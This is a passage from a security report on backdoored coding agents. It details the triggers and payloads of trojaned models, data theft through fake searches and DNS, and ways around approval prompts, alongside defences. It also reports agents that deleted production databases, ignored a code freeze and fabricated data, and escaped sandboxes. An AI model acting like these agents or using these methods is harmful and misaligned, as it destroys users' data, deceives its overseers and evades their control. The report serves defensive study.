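Simple tool use doesn't expose much of this damage. After fine-tuning alone, Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned shop agents did their ordinary work about as well as clean ones. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes an even simpler case, in which the company fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and connected it to an unaltered copy of Pi. When an ordinary office request appeared, the model called a tool to read a file of dummy credentials. Chaos Labs reports no success rate or benchmark scores,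 so the demonstration shows how easily a small model can learn one harmful tool call but gives no evidence that the model could still do useful programming.

### What a harness does before it runs a call

A correctly formatted tool call has no effect until the agent's software runs it. Tanveer makes this point about altered models that produced text in the form of tool calls, and does not claim that any of the calls ran. The software may reject a call, restrict it or ask someone first. In Kerkoporta's tests in the five projects, the payload took effect as often as the model produced it in 11 of 12 settings. With nobody supervising, almost every call the model produced was executed.

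Harnesses differ greatly in what they allow by default. Zhong and colleagues compared six of them. The table's second and third columns cover the harnesses' built-in file tools, and the last covers shell commands.

| Harness | Change a project file | Change a file elsewhere | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Refuses | On, but may offer to run a failed command outside it |
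| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, with the same offer |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | Optional |

Pi would be near the permissive end of this table, since it runs with the permissions of the account that started it and does not ask before every call. Its developers say so and tell users to treat the model's commands as untrusted. Switching from Codex CLI to Pi could therefore change what a backdoored model can do far more than switching to a slightly safer model would.

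These defaults also change. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex asks before it edits files outside the project, whereas Zhong and colleagues recorded a refusal in that case. Codex also asks before a command uses the network, since network access is off by default. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company makes the sandbox compulsory for its own use of Codex and requires approval for unfamiliar internet addresses.

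Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Enterprise customers and people who pay through the API still start with manual approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a session with a model that doesn't support auto mode also starts in manual mode, so a developer using a model from an unknown third party could be the only one reviewing its actions.

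### How often people say yes

Manual approval works only if the person reads the request and understands it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of commands.

Anthropic's controlled test is better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands.

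Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had less to lose than the developer does because they were not working on their own projects. But the stakes were equally low at the beginning and end of each session, so low stakes can't easily explain the decline.

If reviewers caught Kerkoporta's commands at the testers' average rate, the attack's success would fall from 96 per cent to about 83 per cent. At the testers' rate late in a long session, it would fall to about 91 per cent. A classifier that blocked 89 per cent of the commands would reduce it to about 11 per cent. The real figures would depend on how suspicious the commands looked, and the start-up-file payload is probably harder to recognise than a command to delete everything.

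Many users have also chosen to see fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of those rules covered a programming language's interpreter, which can run any program, so Anthropic considers them practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

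Experienced users turn on full automatic approval more often than new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users do so in about 20 per cent of sessions. The software company Cosmic, summarising the same study, puts the share at over 40 per cent by a user's 750th session. Some of this increase may reflect growing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish.

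Automatic approval played a part in 80 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports. This count doesn't measure how risky the practice is, because nobody knows how many sessions used automatic approval without trouble.

Even attentive users may lack the information to decide whether to approve an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask for approval without showing any context. Others, such as Claude Code in manual mode, show the command, which helps only users who can read it. Choosing never to be asked again is more dangerous, since it also approves commands that the user hasn't seen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) summarises work by Michael and Roesner, who similarly found that a permission set in advance may not suit the situation in which the agent later uses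 it.

Refusing a call doesn't necessarily end the attempt, because agents normally look for another way to finish the task. This is useful when the first way was merely inconvenient, but a developer who refuses one request to read the password file might later approve a less obvious command that reads it. Claude Code users seem to pay more attention when they review something larger. They reject 39 per cent of proposed plans and 3 per cent of individual requests, although they also reject plans because they want something done differently.

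### Code that somebody runs later

The permission check happens when the agent acts, but the code it writes may run later. Suppose the agent edits a build script in the developer's project, which Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor would allow without asking. Later that day, the agent asks to build the project. The permission prompt shows a short, familiar command and none of the script, so the developer approves it and the new lines run.

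One of Zhong and colleagues' reports concerned an approval prompt for a Python installation script. Approving it would have authorised any code in the script. They also describe a build that runs a script from a malicious package. The script reads the user's private login key and changes the shell's start-up file. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) writes that in attacks on agents generally, each action may be authorised while the combination causes harm, sometimes weeks after the first step.

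Kerkoporta's start-up-file payload has a similar delay. The agent makes one edit, and from then on the terminal reports the commands that the user types herself. The edit remains after the user closes the agent or deletes the model. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs with coding agents, requires approval for any change outside the user's project and data folders, partly because an agent that edited a start-up file could change its own permissions. Codex makes a project's version-history folder read-only. That folder can contain scripts that run outside the agent's sandbox automatically when the developer saves a version.

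The flaw can also be in the code the model writes. According to Syros and colleagues' summary of the coding version of the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, the trigger made a model write vulnerable code instead of secure code. Paxton-Fear's fine-tuned model also wrote code with a security flaw. Such a model can introduce a flaw without making a suspicious tool call, because the user asked it to write code.

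Code written by an agent may later run with more permissions than the agent had. A company's build system often holds the keys for publishing a new release, and the finished application may have access to a customer database that the developer can't open from her laptop. The agent's sandbox doesn't apply in either place.

A planted flaw is useful to the attacker only if it passes review and testing, it survives later edits, it reaches a machine the attacker can contact, and the attacker finds it there. If each of these four steps had an independent 50% chance of happening, one flaw in 16 would be useful. Those are poor odds against one chosen company, but if 10,000 users each received such a flaw, the attacker could exploit about 625 of them.

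A careful code review gives the developer a better chance of stopping the attack than a permission prompt does. She can read the whole change, run tests on it and ask a colleague to look. Pi's developers recommend reviewing an agent's changes before applying them to another system, but warn that review is not a security boundary. A deliberate flaw can be as small as a missing check on what a visitor types into a form. Programmers often make the same mistake by accident, so a reviewer who found it would probably correct the line and keep using the model.

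Replacing a model doesn't repair the code it has already written. If a team learns that its model has a backdoor, it has to recheck everything the model has contributed since it was installed, including code that passed review. The team can find that code quickly only if it has recorded which model wrote each change.

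## Write access to databases and access to the network

The developer's project folder contains the password to her employer's customer database, and her agent can read the password. Any command the agent runs could log in with the application's permissions, which usually include changing records. A change to the database immediately affects every customer and every program that uses it, whereas if the agent damages a source file, she can restore an earlier version, and nobody else sees the damage until she shares her work.

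### What a wrong write can do

Deleting a table is the most obvious way to damage a database, and the damage is among the easier kinds to repair. The application stops working, so somebody notices within minutes, and the company restores the latest backup. It loses whatever customers have done since that backup, which could be a day's orders if backups are nightly.

Plausible wrong values are harder to repair. Suppose an agent lowers a few invoices by 3 per cent, or swaps the delivery addresses of two customers. The application keeps working, and each night's backup copies the wrong values. If the company keeps its backups for 30 days and notices the problem after 45, every backup it holds contains the error. If it notices after 10 days, it still has a copy from before the change, but restoring that copy would undo ten days of genuine orders. Somebody has to compare the old and new copies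 and decide which differences are errors.

Spot checks can reveal errors sooner. Suppose staff compare 100 randomly chosen orders a day with the payment company's records, and so check 3,000 before the last clean backup expires. They would have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error in time if one order in 1,000 were wrong, but only a 3 per cent chance if one in 100,000 were. An attacker who altered only a few valuable invoices would probably go unnoticed until that backup had expired.

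An agent can also change who has access. It might create an administrator account, or make an existing user an administrator by editing the users table. That edit is an ordinary update, so a rule against creating accounts would not stop it. The new administrator could still log in after the company had deleted the model. Restoring an earlier backup might remove the account, but it would not reverse anything done with it in the meantime, such as copying the customer list.

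Stored text can do harm when another program reads it. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into database queries, warns that attackers may embed instructions in records that a model later reads. A backdoored agent could write such a record itself. For example, an agent that can only add notes to customers' accounts could write that a manager has approved a large refund. A different agent with permission to pay refunds may later read the note and pay, even if its own model has no backdoor. The note stays in the database and its backups after the company replaces the model that wrote it.

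### A refund agent under four grants

The damage a single action can do depends on the rights the company grants to the agent's database account. The table compares four grants that an online shop could give to an agent that reads customers' complaints and decides on refunds. In this example, the shop has 200,000 customers with one order each. A database schema is a named group of tables and the programs stored with them, and is unrelated to the tool schemas that a harness sends to a model.

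| Grant | Worst single action | Would a backup help? |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | One query reads all 200,000 customers' details | No, because the harm is disclosure |
| A procedure that changes one order by up to $100 | One wrong change of $100 | Staff could simply correct the order |
| Update rights on the orders table | One statement overwrites all 200,000 orders | Yes, if somebody notices in time |
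| Ownership of the schema | One statement deletes every table in it | Yes, if the agent can't delete the backups too |

Read-only access prevents the agent from changing data but not from leaking it. This agent exchanges messages with strangers all day and could reveal customers' addresses in its replies, and no backup can make those addresses secret again. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes this kind of attack on a chatbot whose database account could use every table and run any kind of statement. Even without a backdoor in the model, an outside visitor could get it to write and run database commands by asking in plain language.

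The procedure is a short program that the shop's own staff write and store in the database. The agent supplies an order number and an amount, and the procedure rejects any amount over $100. However, this limits only each call, not the total. At one call a second, the agent could change all 200,000 orders in a little over two days and cost the shop up to $20 million, so the shop would also need to limit the daily total.

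An agent with update rights writes its own update statements. A statement meant to change one order needs a condition that identifies that order. Without the condition, the statement changes every order, and programmers sometimes leave it out by accident. Update rights don't allow the agent to delete rows, but it could do similar damage by blanking out every amount and address. It could also reduce every total by 3 per cent, which would take longer to notice.

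The owner of a schema can delete everything in it, including the refund procedure with its $100 limit. If the same account owns the tables, it can also decide who else may use them. A refund agent doesn't need these powers, but it can easily end up with them because the account that created an application's tables owns them, and many companies let the application, and then the agent, keep using that account.

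### Backdoors in models that write queries

SQL is the language most databases use for reading and changing data. A text-to-SQL model turns an ordinary question into an SQL statement, so people who can't program can use a company's data. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) pointed out that an insider at a model's supplier could add malicious statements to the training data, and that the model might still do well on ordinary tests. *TrojanSQL* (2023) reported attack success rates of up to 99 per cent for fine-tuned models and 89 per cent for language models guided only by prompts.

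*Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ToxicSQL, a method designed to make such attacks harder to notice. The attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it on a hub and waits for people to connect it to their databases. The triggers are small features of the user's question, such as a common computing term or a slightly unusual punctuation mark, so users may set them off unknowingly.

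The researchers trained models to produce four payloads. Two of them disable the condition that limits a query, so that a question about patients with one allergy returns every patient. A third makes the database wait, in one version for nearly three hours, which could slow it down for every user. The fourth answers the question correctly and then deletes the table.

Lin and colleagues used three open models with between 60 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and Spider, a public collection of questions with their correct queries. Some tests used databases that the models had not seen in training. An attack counted as successful only if the statement contained the payload and the database could run it. The highest success rate was 85.81 per cent. When poisoned examples made up only 0.44 per cent of the training set, or about 31 questions added to 7,000, the rate was still 79.41 per cent.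 They also report that existing defences were ineffective.

These models are small by current standards, and each only had to write one query, not complete a long task. Anyone who reads SQL can also easily see the malicious part, but the people who most need a text-to-SQL model can't read SQL and may see only the result. If a manager asks how many patients have an allergy and gets the total number of patients, the answer may not look wrong.

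*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* recommends read-only execution as one protection. This would block the ToxicSQL payload that deletes data, but the other three payloads only read data and would still work. Removing a condition from a query is most serious when a database holds many customers' records and only that condition separates them. If a model with update rights left the condition out of an update, it would overwrite every row.

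### Agents that deleted production data

Since July 2025, several agents running commercial models have deleted data that people were using. These were errors, and there is no sign that the models had backdoors.

In the best-known case, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which sells AI programming tools. He had been working with it for nine days, according to a press report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. The freeze evidently relied on the agent following instructions, because its account could still delete the data.

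According to SFist (2025), the agent then fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. The invented records could have caused problems for longer than the deletion, because a company soon notices a missing table but can keep using a plausible false customer record for years.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026. Leib (2026) gives founder Jeremy Crane's account in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is for testing, when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.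 The volume contained the live database, which was deleted in about nine seconds.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab of Railway explains how the agent was able to do this. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine and sent it to Railway with a request to delete the volume. The token was valid for everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Anyone deleting a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a request from a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay for programs.

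PocketOS's ordinary backups appeared to have been deleted with the volume, but Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes Crane helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and treats about three months of data as permanently lost, which proved wrong.

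Such backups don't cover every kind of loss. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had lost a schema asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that the case was very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, for which Railway keeps a snapshot. A refund agent that owned its schema could run the same command, regardless of who ran it in this case.

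On 28 July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied a developer's live database while repairing its structure. The AI Incident Database records this as *Incident 1676*, relying on the developer's own report. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database tool, that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a disposable database to work in, but the agent gave it the live database's address, so Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the contents.

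Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, explains that the tool wipes the disposable database at the start of every run without asking. The agent's command was a request to compare two structures, which doesn't suggest deletion, so a reviewer would have had to recognise the address. Madden also mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables in response to a warning about a database's structure, and another that deleted a cloud database and its snapshots. Files are equally exposed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server erasing a finished season.

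Madden blames the tools more than the agents. Warnings do little to stop an agent, partly because the error message often includes the option to override the warning. Madden has a commercial interest, since the post promotes a version of Prisma that has no reset command, but Railway also responded to its incident by changing what its own system would accept. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the database password from connecting directly and running any command, and the developer's agent has that password.

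Most of the reported cases are deletions, which people notice. A backdoored model with the same access could do more harm than these agents did by accident. It could delete the backups before the database, or change a few values and leave everything running until the last clean backup expired.

### A connection that works in both directions

The PocketOS agent deleted a database over the internet, so its network access was in effect write access. An outbound connection also lets an agent send data out, and any reply can contain new instructions.

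If the agent fetches a page from an attacker's server, the page becomes part of the context that determines the model's next action. The attacker can change the page every day, so a model that passed 10,000 tests in March could behave differently in April even though its weights and file hash are the same.

In Syros and colleagues' attack, the attacker chose the payload before publishing the model and had no control afterwards. If the model instead contacts a server the attacker controls, the attacker can decide later what to do and choose differently for each victim. Prompt injection can also steer an unaltered model, but an attacker can train a backdoored model to contact a particular server and to respond to hints that a filter or a human reader would treat as ordinary information.

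### Theft disguised as a search

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) describes a backdoor called Back-Reveal that uses a network connection in both directions. The attacker publishes a model advertised as specialising in some line of work, and runs a server that looks like a documentation site. The victim's agent can make web requests and has a memory that stores details such as the user's name, email address and location.

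The trigger is a combination of ordinary terms from that line of work. When they appear in a question, the model looks up the user's details in memory, as an honest assistant might. It then puts those details into a request that looks like a search of the attacker's site. It can also run a genuine search in the same step, and it answers the question helpfully.

Zhang and Pei fine-tuned three open models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters and aimed the attack at people who stream video, people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. The models looked up the details and then called the attacker's server in response to 94.3 to 98.8 per cent of questions containing the trigger, depending on the model, the audience and the length of the trigger. With triggers of two or more words, no more than 0.3 per cent of general questions set off the backdoor. Scores on a test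 of ordinary conversation fell by 0.9 per cent. Zhang and Pei ran the experiments in a sandbox with invented users.

The low rate of accidental activation applies to general questions. A carer who chose the model for its medical knowledge would often use the trigger words, as the attacker intends.

The attacker can also use the server's replies to steer the conversation. If the attacker has a user's name but not her location, the server might reply that network speeds vary by region, prompting the model to ask the user where she is. Filters for hostile instructions in search results usually let such remarks through. The filters in these tests checked only the server's replies, but the stolen data was in the outgoing request.

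Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns of conversation could reveal about 7.8 of ten personal details. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that the user keeps talking and answers every question. If the conversation had only a one-in-four chance of continuing usefully at each turn, the estimate would fall to about 0.8. The 7.8 figure also seems to treat each turn as a separate attempt with roughly a 79 per cent chance of success. The paper's formula for less cooperative users instead ends the attack at the first failure, and at the same success rate it yields only about 5.2 details, even with full cooperation. The experiment is good evidence that the model will send data when triggered, but much weaker evidence of how much an attacker would collect over a conversation.

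Chaos Labs says its small backdoored Qwen model sends the credentials it collects and the session record to an outside address. The trace the company published ends after the model reads the dummy file, so it doesn't show any data leaving the machine. The company suggests a serious attacker would have the model wait until it had access to something valuable, because every theft risks discovery and the attacker might not get a second chance.

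Chaos Labs introduces the experiment with an imaginary company that runs models on its own servers to keep its data private. The developer chose a local model for the same reason, but her employer's code can still leave the laptop if the agent can open connections to other machines.

### Permissions that are safe only apart

Stealing data requires access to something private and a way to send it out, so an agent that can only read customer records or only search the web cannot do it on its own. Other harms also depend on a combination of permissions, and those permissions may belong to different programs.

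| One permission | Another permission | What they allow together |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | Make web requests | Send the records to an outsider |
| Read files on a laptop | Reach the hosting provider | Use a stored token to delete a database, as at PocketOS |
| Write notes on customers' accounts | Read the notes and pay refunds, held by another agent | Obtain a payment that the first agent could not make |
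| Edit a project's files | Run those files, held by a company's build system | Run code with the build system's keys |

Suppose the shop gives its read-only refund agent a web search tool so that it can look up delivery problems. A backdoored model could now send all 200,000 customers' details to an outsider without changing any records. At 100 characters per customer, that would be 20 million characters, or more than 13,000 requests of 1,500 characters each. Somebody might notice that many requests, but a database password would fit in a single one.

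An unaltered model would normally put the shop at risk only if a hostile message or web page also reached the agent. A backdoored model already contains the attacker's instructions, so limiting the agent to trusted pages and messages would not remove the danger.

Zhang and Pei suggest separating the tools that read private memory from those that write to the network, so that a single run can't use both without explicit permission. They haven't tested this. Splitting the tools between two agents would not be enough if the agents shared a database, because one could store what it had read and the other could look it up and send it.

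People can easily miss these combinations if they approve tools one at a time. An agent with $n$ tools has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of tools, so 5 tools make 10 pairs and 10 tools make 45. Some of the ways an agent can send data out are also hard to recognise. The refund agent's replies go to anyone who starts a chat, and a coding agent can publish a secret by saving it in a public code repository.

The developer gave her agent only one tool, a shell, but the agent can use it to read the configuration file, log in to the customer database and connect to any address her laptop can reach.

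## Limiting what an untrusted model can do

The developer can't establish whether her model would ever steal or destroy data, but she can limit what happens if it tries.

An instruction in the system prompt won't prevent a model from running a harmful command it was tuned to run. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, whenever it had a shell, it began by reading a secret from its environment and sending it to an outside server. They then tried four system prompts that forbade this, for instance by banning shell commands before the first answer. The model ran its command in all 20 trials.

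Warnings work somewhat better with unaltered models, but not well enough to rely on. Matsuoka describes the AgentWorm experiment, in which a hostile message spread between agents running ordinary models. The most specific warning cut the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent, while a sandbox, which the operating system enforces whatever the model produces, cut it to zero.

The safest approach is therefore to assume that the model is hostile and to put every limit in software that it can't change. Matsuoka lists five conditions for a theft: access to a secret, a trigger, the authority to act, a route out and somebody to receive the data. The developer can't control the trigger or the receiver, but removing any one of the other three prevents the theft, even if she never learns that the model had a backdoor.

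### Isolated execution without secrets

A sandbox runs the agent's commands in a container or virtual machine that holds only the files the user puts there. The developer would put a copy of her project in the sandbox and nothing from her home folder. If the model had Kerkoporta's start-up-file payload, it would edit a file that disappears when she discards the container. If the model deleted everything it could reach, she would lose the copy and whatever work the agent had done since she last saved that work.

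A sandbox wouldn't protect the database password, because the password is in the project folder. She has to take it out and let the agent test its code on a disposable database of invented records. She should also change the password, since the project's version history may still contain the old one. When Haryati and Zychlinski ran their model in a container without the secret, it still ran its command but sent nothing. Their payload looked for a single secret in a known place. A real attacker's payload might search more widely, so she needs to check everything she copies into the sandbox.

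Code written by a sandboxed agent can still do harm, because the user will eventually take it out of the sandbox and run it with her own permissions. The sandbox may also have a flaw that lets the agent escape. A container shares the host operating system's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is harder to escape but slower to start. In 2026, capable agents broke out of test environments and into real organisations' systems several times, in some cases because somebody had left internet access on by mistake.

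*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, warns that sandboxing can slow an agent down. For a single developer, the bigger drawback is probably the afternoon it takes to set up build tools and test data. Even that seems to put people off. Matsuoka cites a check of 82 public configurations for OpenClaw, the agent used in the worm experiment, none of which had the sandbox switched on.

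### Narrow, short-lived credentials

When an agent needs access to a real system, a separate program called a broker can keep the password outside the sandbox. The agent requests an operation, and the broker checks the request, adds the password and returns the result. Because the model never receives the password, it can't send it to anyone or try it on another system.

If the agent must hold a credential itself, the company can issue one that covers a single project and expires quickly. If PocketOS's agent had held a token limited to the test environment, it could not have deleted the live database.

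Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. A thief who steals a 90-day credential at a random point in its life can use it for 45 days on average, compared with seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute credential. Short expiry works well against criminals who collect credentials to sell, but poorly against a script that uses each one as soon as it arrives. Limiting what the credential gives access to helps in both cases.

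Neither a broker nor a short-lived credential stops the agent from misusing the access it has. Some services make this problem worse by offering only keys that grant full access. A broker also takes work to maintain, and it is an attractive target because it holds the real passwords.

Haryati and Zychlinski also recommend planting a false credential that no legitimate program would use. Any attempt to log in with it reveals a theft, however the data got out. This takes little work to set up and should produce very few false alarms, but it gives no warning until someone tries to use the credential.

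### Database roles and stored procedures

An agent that works with a database should have its own account, separate from the application's. The database administrator can restrict that account to running stored procedures and reading a view, which shows only chosen rows and columns. The shop's refund agent needs only the refund procedure and a view of open complaints. The database enforces these limits regardless of what SQL the model writes.

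The restriction fails if the agent can find another account's password. Matsuoka notes more generally that removing a permission reduces harm only if every route to the target passes through the same check.

Many business systems don't offer such fine control, so a company may have to put a proxy in front of them. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested one based on a product of their employer, the data company Redpanda. The proxy forbids every call by default. The data's owner writes rules that permit some calls, and the rules for a particular agent can narrow those permissions but never widen them. Before passing on a result, the proxy removes any records or fields the agent shouldn't receive.

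The proxy was tested with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work requests. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. Failures fell from 57.6 per cent of trials, when the agents had only written instructions, to 0.2 per cent with the proxy. The reduction was 41.2 percentage points when each group of related tasks counted equally, which is probably a fairer measure. A few agents still worked out protected information from results they were allowed to see.

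The agents also completed fewer of the user's tasks, 60.9 per cent instead of 79.1 per cent. But some of the tasks they no longer completed had involved exposing protected data, and the share of trials in which they did useful work without exposing it rose by 21.8 percentage points.

None of the four models had a planted backdoor, and Millstone and colleagues exclude supply-chain attacks from their claims. But their design assumes that an agent may attempt any call for any reason, so we can infer that it should block a forbidden call just as reliably if a backdoor produced it. This inference covers only forbidden calls. A model trained to piece together hidden values from permitted ones might do so more often than these models did.

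### Staged writes and a rollback period

With staged writes, the agent does not have permission to change live records. It adds each proposed change to a table. A second program with its own account checks the proposals, waits for a set time, then saves the old values and applies the changes. Railway similarly waits 48 hours before deleting a storage volume.

The second program can apply rules to a whole batch, such as holding any batch that changes more than 50 orders. If the agent left the condition out of an update and proposed changing all 200,000 orders, the program would hold the batch and the live table would stay unchanged. If staff find a bad change after it takes effect, they can use the saved values to reverse only the agent's changes. Restoring a backup would also erase genuine orders placed since the backup was made.

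The limits don't catch small, plausible errors, and the saved values are useful only if someone notices the error before the company deletes them. A rollback can't recall an email or a bank transfer, so the program has to hold these back until the waiting period ends. The wait delays customers' refunds, and staff may edit an order while the agent's change to it is pending. A shop could reasonably apply small refunds at once and delay only the large ones.

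The agent must have no rights over the saved values or the backups. Matsuoka recommends separate credentials for backups and at least one copy kept offline or administered separately, because a destructive payload may attack the means of recovery first.

### Lists of permitted addresses

An outbound filter blocks every connection except those to approved addresses. It would have stopped ProjectDiscovery's model from sending credentials to the company's server, and the model in Back-Reveal from contacting the attacker's fake documentation site. It also prevents a model from fetching new instructions from servers like these.

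The filter has to cover the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up the numerical address behind a site's name. Developers often leave DNS open because so much software depends on it. Haryati and Zychlinski's model sent its secret out through DNS while a firewall blocked all other traffic. When they allowed lookups only for approved names, nothing got out. The refused lookups also appeared in a log, where an administrator could have noticed the problem.

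An approved address is still a risk if outsiders can receive data there, as with the credential stealer that used a Hugging Face repository. A company can avoid this risk by keeping copies of the packages and models it needs on a private server and letting the agent reach only that server.

The drawback is that the agent can't reach anything nobody thought to approve. Haryati and Zychlinski found that a completely offline sandbox contained their attack, but they say most agents would be of little use without a network. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a similar restriction, a list of approved payees for a banking agent, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 100 to 80 per cent. That figure is very rough because one blocked task caused the whole fall, but the task was a legitimate first payment to somebody new, which any such list will block.

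### Approval of irreversible actions

A person should approve irreversible actions, such as paying out a large sum, writing to someone outside the company or publishing a software release. The list of actions that need approval has to be short, because people who see many requests soon approve almost all of them. If an agent makes 300 calls a day and three need approval, the developer can read all three carefully.

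An approval request should show what the software is about to do, not the model's description of it. For a database change, the software can run the statement provisionally, count the affected rows and then undo it. A manager who can't read SQL will still see that something is wrong if the request shows that a single refund would change 200,000 orders.

In Millstone and colleagues' design, the proxy stores the held call where the agent can't alter it. Only an authorised person can release it, and the approval applies to that exact call. If nobody answers in time, the proxy refuses the call. Their experiment didn't test this kind of long-lasting approval, so they have no figures on how well people would use it.

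An approver will still miss a harmful action that looks ordinary, such as a refund for a believable but false complaint. Approval also takes staff time, and an agent that works overnight may wait until morning for approval.

### Logs the model cannot alter

A log can reveal damage while the old values still exist and identify which records to repair, but it can't prevent the damage. It has to be kept where the agent can't change it. If the agent's commands run under the developer's account, they can edit any log in the developer's home folder.

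Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank logs by how well they resist tampering. Anybody with access can change an ordinary file unnoticed. An append-only log accepts new entries but no deletions. A hash chain goes further by giving each entry $e_i$ a fingerprint that also depends on the previous entry's fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(e_i,\,h_{i-1}).$$

Changing one log entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. Someone able to rewrite the whole file could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the strongest logs also carry digital signatures made with a key that the agent can't reach.

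Nian and colleagues found that checking each tool call before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. At 300 calls a day, that is about two and a half seconds.

A log with too little detail can be almost useless. If it records that the agent called the refund procedure but not the order number or amount, the shop can't tell which refunds to check. The log should also include refused calls. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked the first version. Without the blocked attempt in the log, an investigator can't tell whether the agent did its job or found a way round the policy.

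Detailed logs contain customers' data, so the logs themselves need protection. Somebody also has to read them. In Haryati and Zychlinski's test, the refused lookups were recorded in the log while the agent carried on. An automatic monitor like the one tested on SilentCall can check every entry, but a person still has to respond to its alarms.

### Which defences against prompt injection carry over

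*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that OWASP, which publishes widely used security guidance, ranks prompt injection as the most serious risk to agents. Many defences were therefore built to stop malicious text, and some don't protect against a model that is itself malicious. For example, a filter that searches documents for hidden instructions won't find any if the attacker has trained them into the model's weights and an ordinary phrase triggers them.

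CaMeL, a more ambitious defence that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models, as Nikolaou and colleagues explain. The planner receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The reader, which has no tools, extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and applies the company's rules before every tool call.

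Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob the time of a meeting. The planner writes a program that fetches recent messages, asks the reader for Bob's address and sends him a message. A hostile message could make the reader return the wrong address, but it couldn't add a step to the program. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) sets out the same reasoning formally, showing that nothing hidden in untrusted content can make the planner call a tool because the planner never sees that content. A rule that blocks messages to any address taken from an untrusted source can deal with the wrong address. Matsuoka reports that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, with its security guarantee in place.

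CaMeL's separation fails if the planner has a backdoor. The planner sees the user's request, which can contain the trigger, and can then write the attacker's step into the program. This is an inference from the design, as CaMeL was built and tested against injected text.

The labels may not help either, because Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL treats a fixed value that the planner writes into its program as trusted. A rule that rejects only untrusted recipients would therefore accept the attacker's address if the planner supplied it, while a rule that lists the permitted recipients would reject it. Nikolaou and colleagues say that CaMeL's rules can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is corrupt, but a company that suspects its planner would have to write rules that don't assume the planner is trustworthy.

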